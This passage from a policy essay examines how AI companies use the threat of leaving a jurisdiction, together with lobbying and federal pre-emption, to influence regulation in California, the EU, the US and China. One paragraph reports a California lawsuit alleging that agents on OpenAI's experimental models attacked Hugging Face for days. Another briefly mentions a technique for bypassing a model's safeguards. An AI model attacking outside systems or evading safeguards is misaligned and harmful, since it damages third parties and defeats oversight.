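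The warnings may therefore have helped to delay and weaken regulation, but they did not prevent it. Anthropic supported SB 53, and a milder bill was likely to meet less opposition. The companies' decision to stay is weak evidence of whether they would have left under the stricter bill.

### OpenAI's promise to stay

In 2025, OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, needed California's consent to turn its business into a for-profit company that could raise money more freely. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining whether this would misuse charitable assets. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). About $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring (Outlook Business, *OpenAI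 Executives have Discussed Moving Out of California as Political Pushback Grows*). OpenAI said it had no active plans to move.

Moving OpenAI's headquarters to Texas would not by itself have ended the inquiries in California or Delaware. The California attorney general's authority also covers non-profits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's parent was incorporated in Delaware, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes the separate review by that state's attorney general.

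California settled with OpenAI in October. Under their memorandum (OpenAI and California Attorney General's Office, 2025), the state agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would keep control of the new company. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can order the company to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

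OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta listed this among the concessions he had won. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the promise had helped win approval for the recapitalization plan. If so, the option to leave was valuable to OpenAI even though it stayed, because it could offer to give that option up.

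OpenAI did not entirely give up the option to leave California. Its promise to stay is subject to the directors' legal duties and to the non-profit's ability to pursue its mission. OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to moving its headquarters out of the state, far less than most international organisations require. But neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes about it, so it binds OpenAI more tightly than the voluntary commitments described earlier. Critics were still not satisfied, and Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) points to unanswered questions about what would keep the non-profit independent.

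Despite OpenAI's promise to stay, California sued the company in November 2026 over an incident that July, when agents running on its experimental models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. A state may feel freer to sue a company that has promised to stay, although an incident this serious might have led to a lawsuit anyway.

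### What a company can take with it

An AI company could leave California much more easily than it could leave the United States. It has both movable wealth, like Hirschman's merchants, and fixed wealth, like his landowners. It can copy a model to another country in hours, but its employees and data centres are much harder to move.

Employees are probably AI companies' strongest tie to California. In its memorandum with the state, OpenAI attributes much of its growth to the talent and ideas available there. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so engineers who refused to move could join a nearby rival, and a company that left might lose the people it needed most.

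Data centres do little to keep a company in California, because many of the largest are elsewhere. OpenAI has a huge one in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built one in Memphis, Tennessee. Data centres do help keep companies in the United States, because a replacement abroad would take years to build and need a lot of electricity. It would also need advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs, and the US government can restrict their export.

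Government contracts give AI companies another reason to stay in the US. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Moving to another state would not affect this work, but moving abroad might. Rules that apply to anyone selling in a jurisdiction are also hard to escape by moving, because the customers stay there.

A smaller developer that rents its computers and employs fifty people could leave a country more easily than any of these companies. But the larger companies are wealthy enough to lose one market's customers for months while they wait for better terms, and a government would lose more if one of them left.

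Some governments have tried to attract AI companies. In 2026, Austria sought to bring leading AI developers to the EU after a dispute between Anthropic and the American government. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) describes legal stability as Europe's new advantage but questions whether it can make up for America's advantage in computing power. Governments would then be competing to offer predictable rules rather than weak ones. No leading developer seems to have accepted Austria's invitation.

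### Asking Washington to overrule a state

A company that dislikes a state's rule can also ask Congress to override it with a federal law, which is called pre-emption. In the example above, the company would save the 8 a year that compliance costs without spending 5 on a move or giving up 15 in profit. Pre-emption can also override a rule that applies to sellers, which a company can't escape by moving.

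Federal pre-emption also affects more people than one company's move. When a company leaves, the state's law still binds those that stay. Pre-emption frees all of them, and the state's residents lose any protection that federal law does not replace. In Hirschman's terms, a company that lobbies Washington for pre-emption uses voice to get the effect of exit from California.

Companies have reasonable arguments for a single national standard. It would be cheaper to follow than fifty different state standards, and companies could not escape it by moving to another state. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on the most advanced models, covering safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Whether the public would gain from replacing these laws depends on how strong the national standard is.

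Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The dispute resumed in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing tougher safety laws, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). The federal government could have blocked a model only if a catastrophe was imminent and nothing else could prevent it. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar"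 and argued that people would be safer with no new law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds came from California's existing law, though he accepted that it might be time to reconsider them. California's law uses the same figures to determine which dangers a company must plan for, but the draft would also have used them to limit when the government could stop a model. Anthropic later called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, *The Next Web* reported.

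On 15 October, the day before the draft became public, Anthropic wrote to Newsom in support of stronger rules in California. It proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to pause a dangerous model, including its use inside the company. Outside auditors would work within leading developers, which would pay for them through a state-run fund so that no company paid its own auditor directly. Five days later, OpenAI sent its own recommendations, which supported auditors and controls for shutting models down but not court orders to block them, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*.

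Critics had reason to ask which laws would remain in force, because Anthropic was asking California to take on new powers while its draft national law would have let the federal government override some of them. A company can still sincerely want stronger rules in California now and a single national law later.

### Governments that limit exit

Governments can also stop a company from taking its technology elsewhere. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore shut off both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic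 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the technique had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but objected, saying the government should block models only through a fair and transparent legal process.

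The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, says it did so after a review of national security concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

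Anthropic could not have escaped this order by moving to Vienna, because it could not have let Austrian engineers use the models. It also does not seem to have threatened to leave. It complained publicly, negotiated and had its models back within three weeks. This gives some support to Leonard Schoppa's argument that people who cannot leave may still have influence, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of customers, unlike most of the people he had in mind.

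The order also changed how some executives saw regulation. They had avoided written rules, but the government still had power over them. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people in the industry who had backed Trump's promise to deregulate now thought his sudden interventions were worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

In October 2026 China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. A Chinese developer could therefore keep its foreign customers but could not freely move the technology out of China. Models that a company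 has already made public are exempt, so the controls would have less effect on developers that release their work openly.

### How often threats worked

| Episode | Threat or warning | What the company did | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the EU, 2023 | To cease operations if it could not comply | Withdrew the threat after two days | Adopted changes OpenAI had sought before the threat |
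| Meta and the EU, 2024 | To withhold multimodal models | Withheld them | Clarified the existing privacy law |
| SB 1047, 2024 | That engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California | Leading developers stayed | Vetoed the bill and passed a milder law a year later |
| OpenAI and California, 2025 | Private discussion of moving | Promised to stay | Approved the restructuring, with safety conditions |

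None of these episodes clearly shows a government changing a rule because a company threatened to leave. California's two decisions are the most plausible examples, since the state had the most jobs and tax revenue to lose. In Europe, OpenAI achieved more by lobbying than by threatening to leave, and Meta gave up customers without getting the privacy law changed.

However, the public record could easily understate the effect of exit. As in the longer version of the exit and voice game, companies that could credibly leave may never have to complain, because a legislator who worries about losing them may leave a strict clause out of the first draft. Companies can also make threats in private, and a governor who gives in to one has good reason to explain the decision some other way. Public threats may mostly come from companies that failed to get what they wanted in private.

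Lobbying makes the effect even harder to measure. A company that asks for a change may be offering good technical advice or relying on an official's fear that it will leave, and that fear can influence the official even if the company never mentions leaving. Records like those Perrigo obtained help because researchers can compare drafts from before and after each request, but the records cannot show what an official feared.

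California has more AI companies than any other state, yet it enacted its law before New York and Illinois enacted theirs. New York's legislature had passed a bill in June 2025, three months before California's did, but the governor did not sign it until that December. If fear of exit strongly discouraged regulation, the places with the most AI companies should have been the slowest to act. California may still have passed a weaker law than it would have if the companies had been unable to leave.
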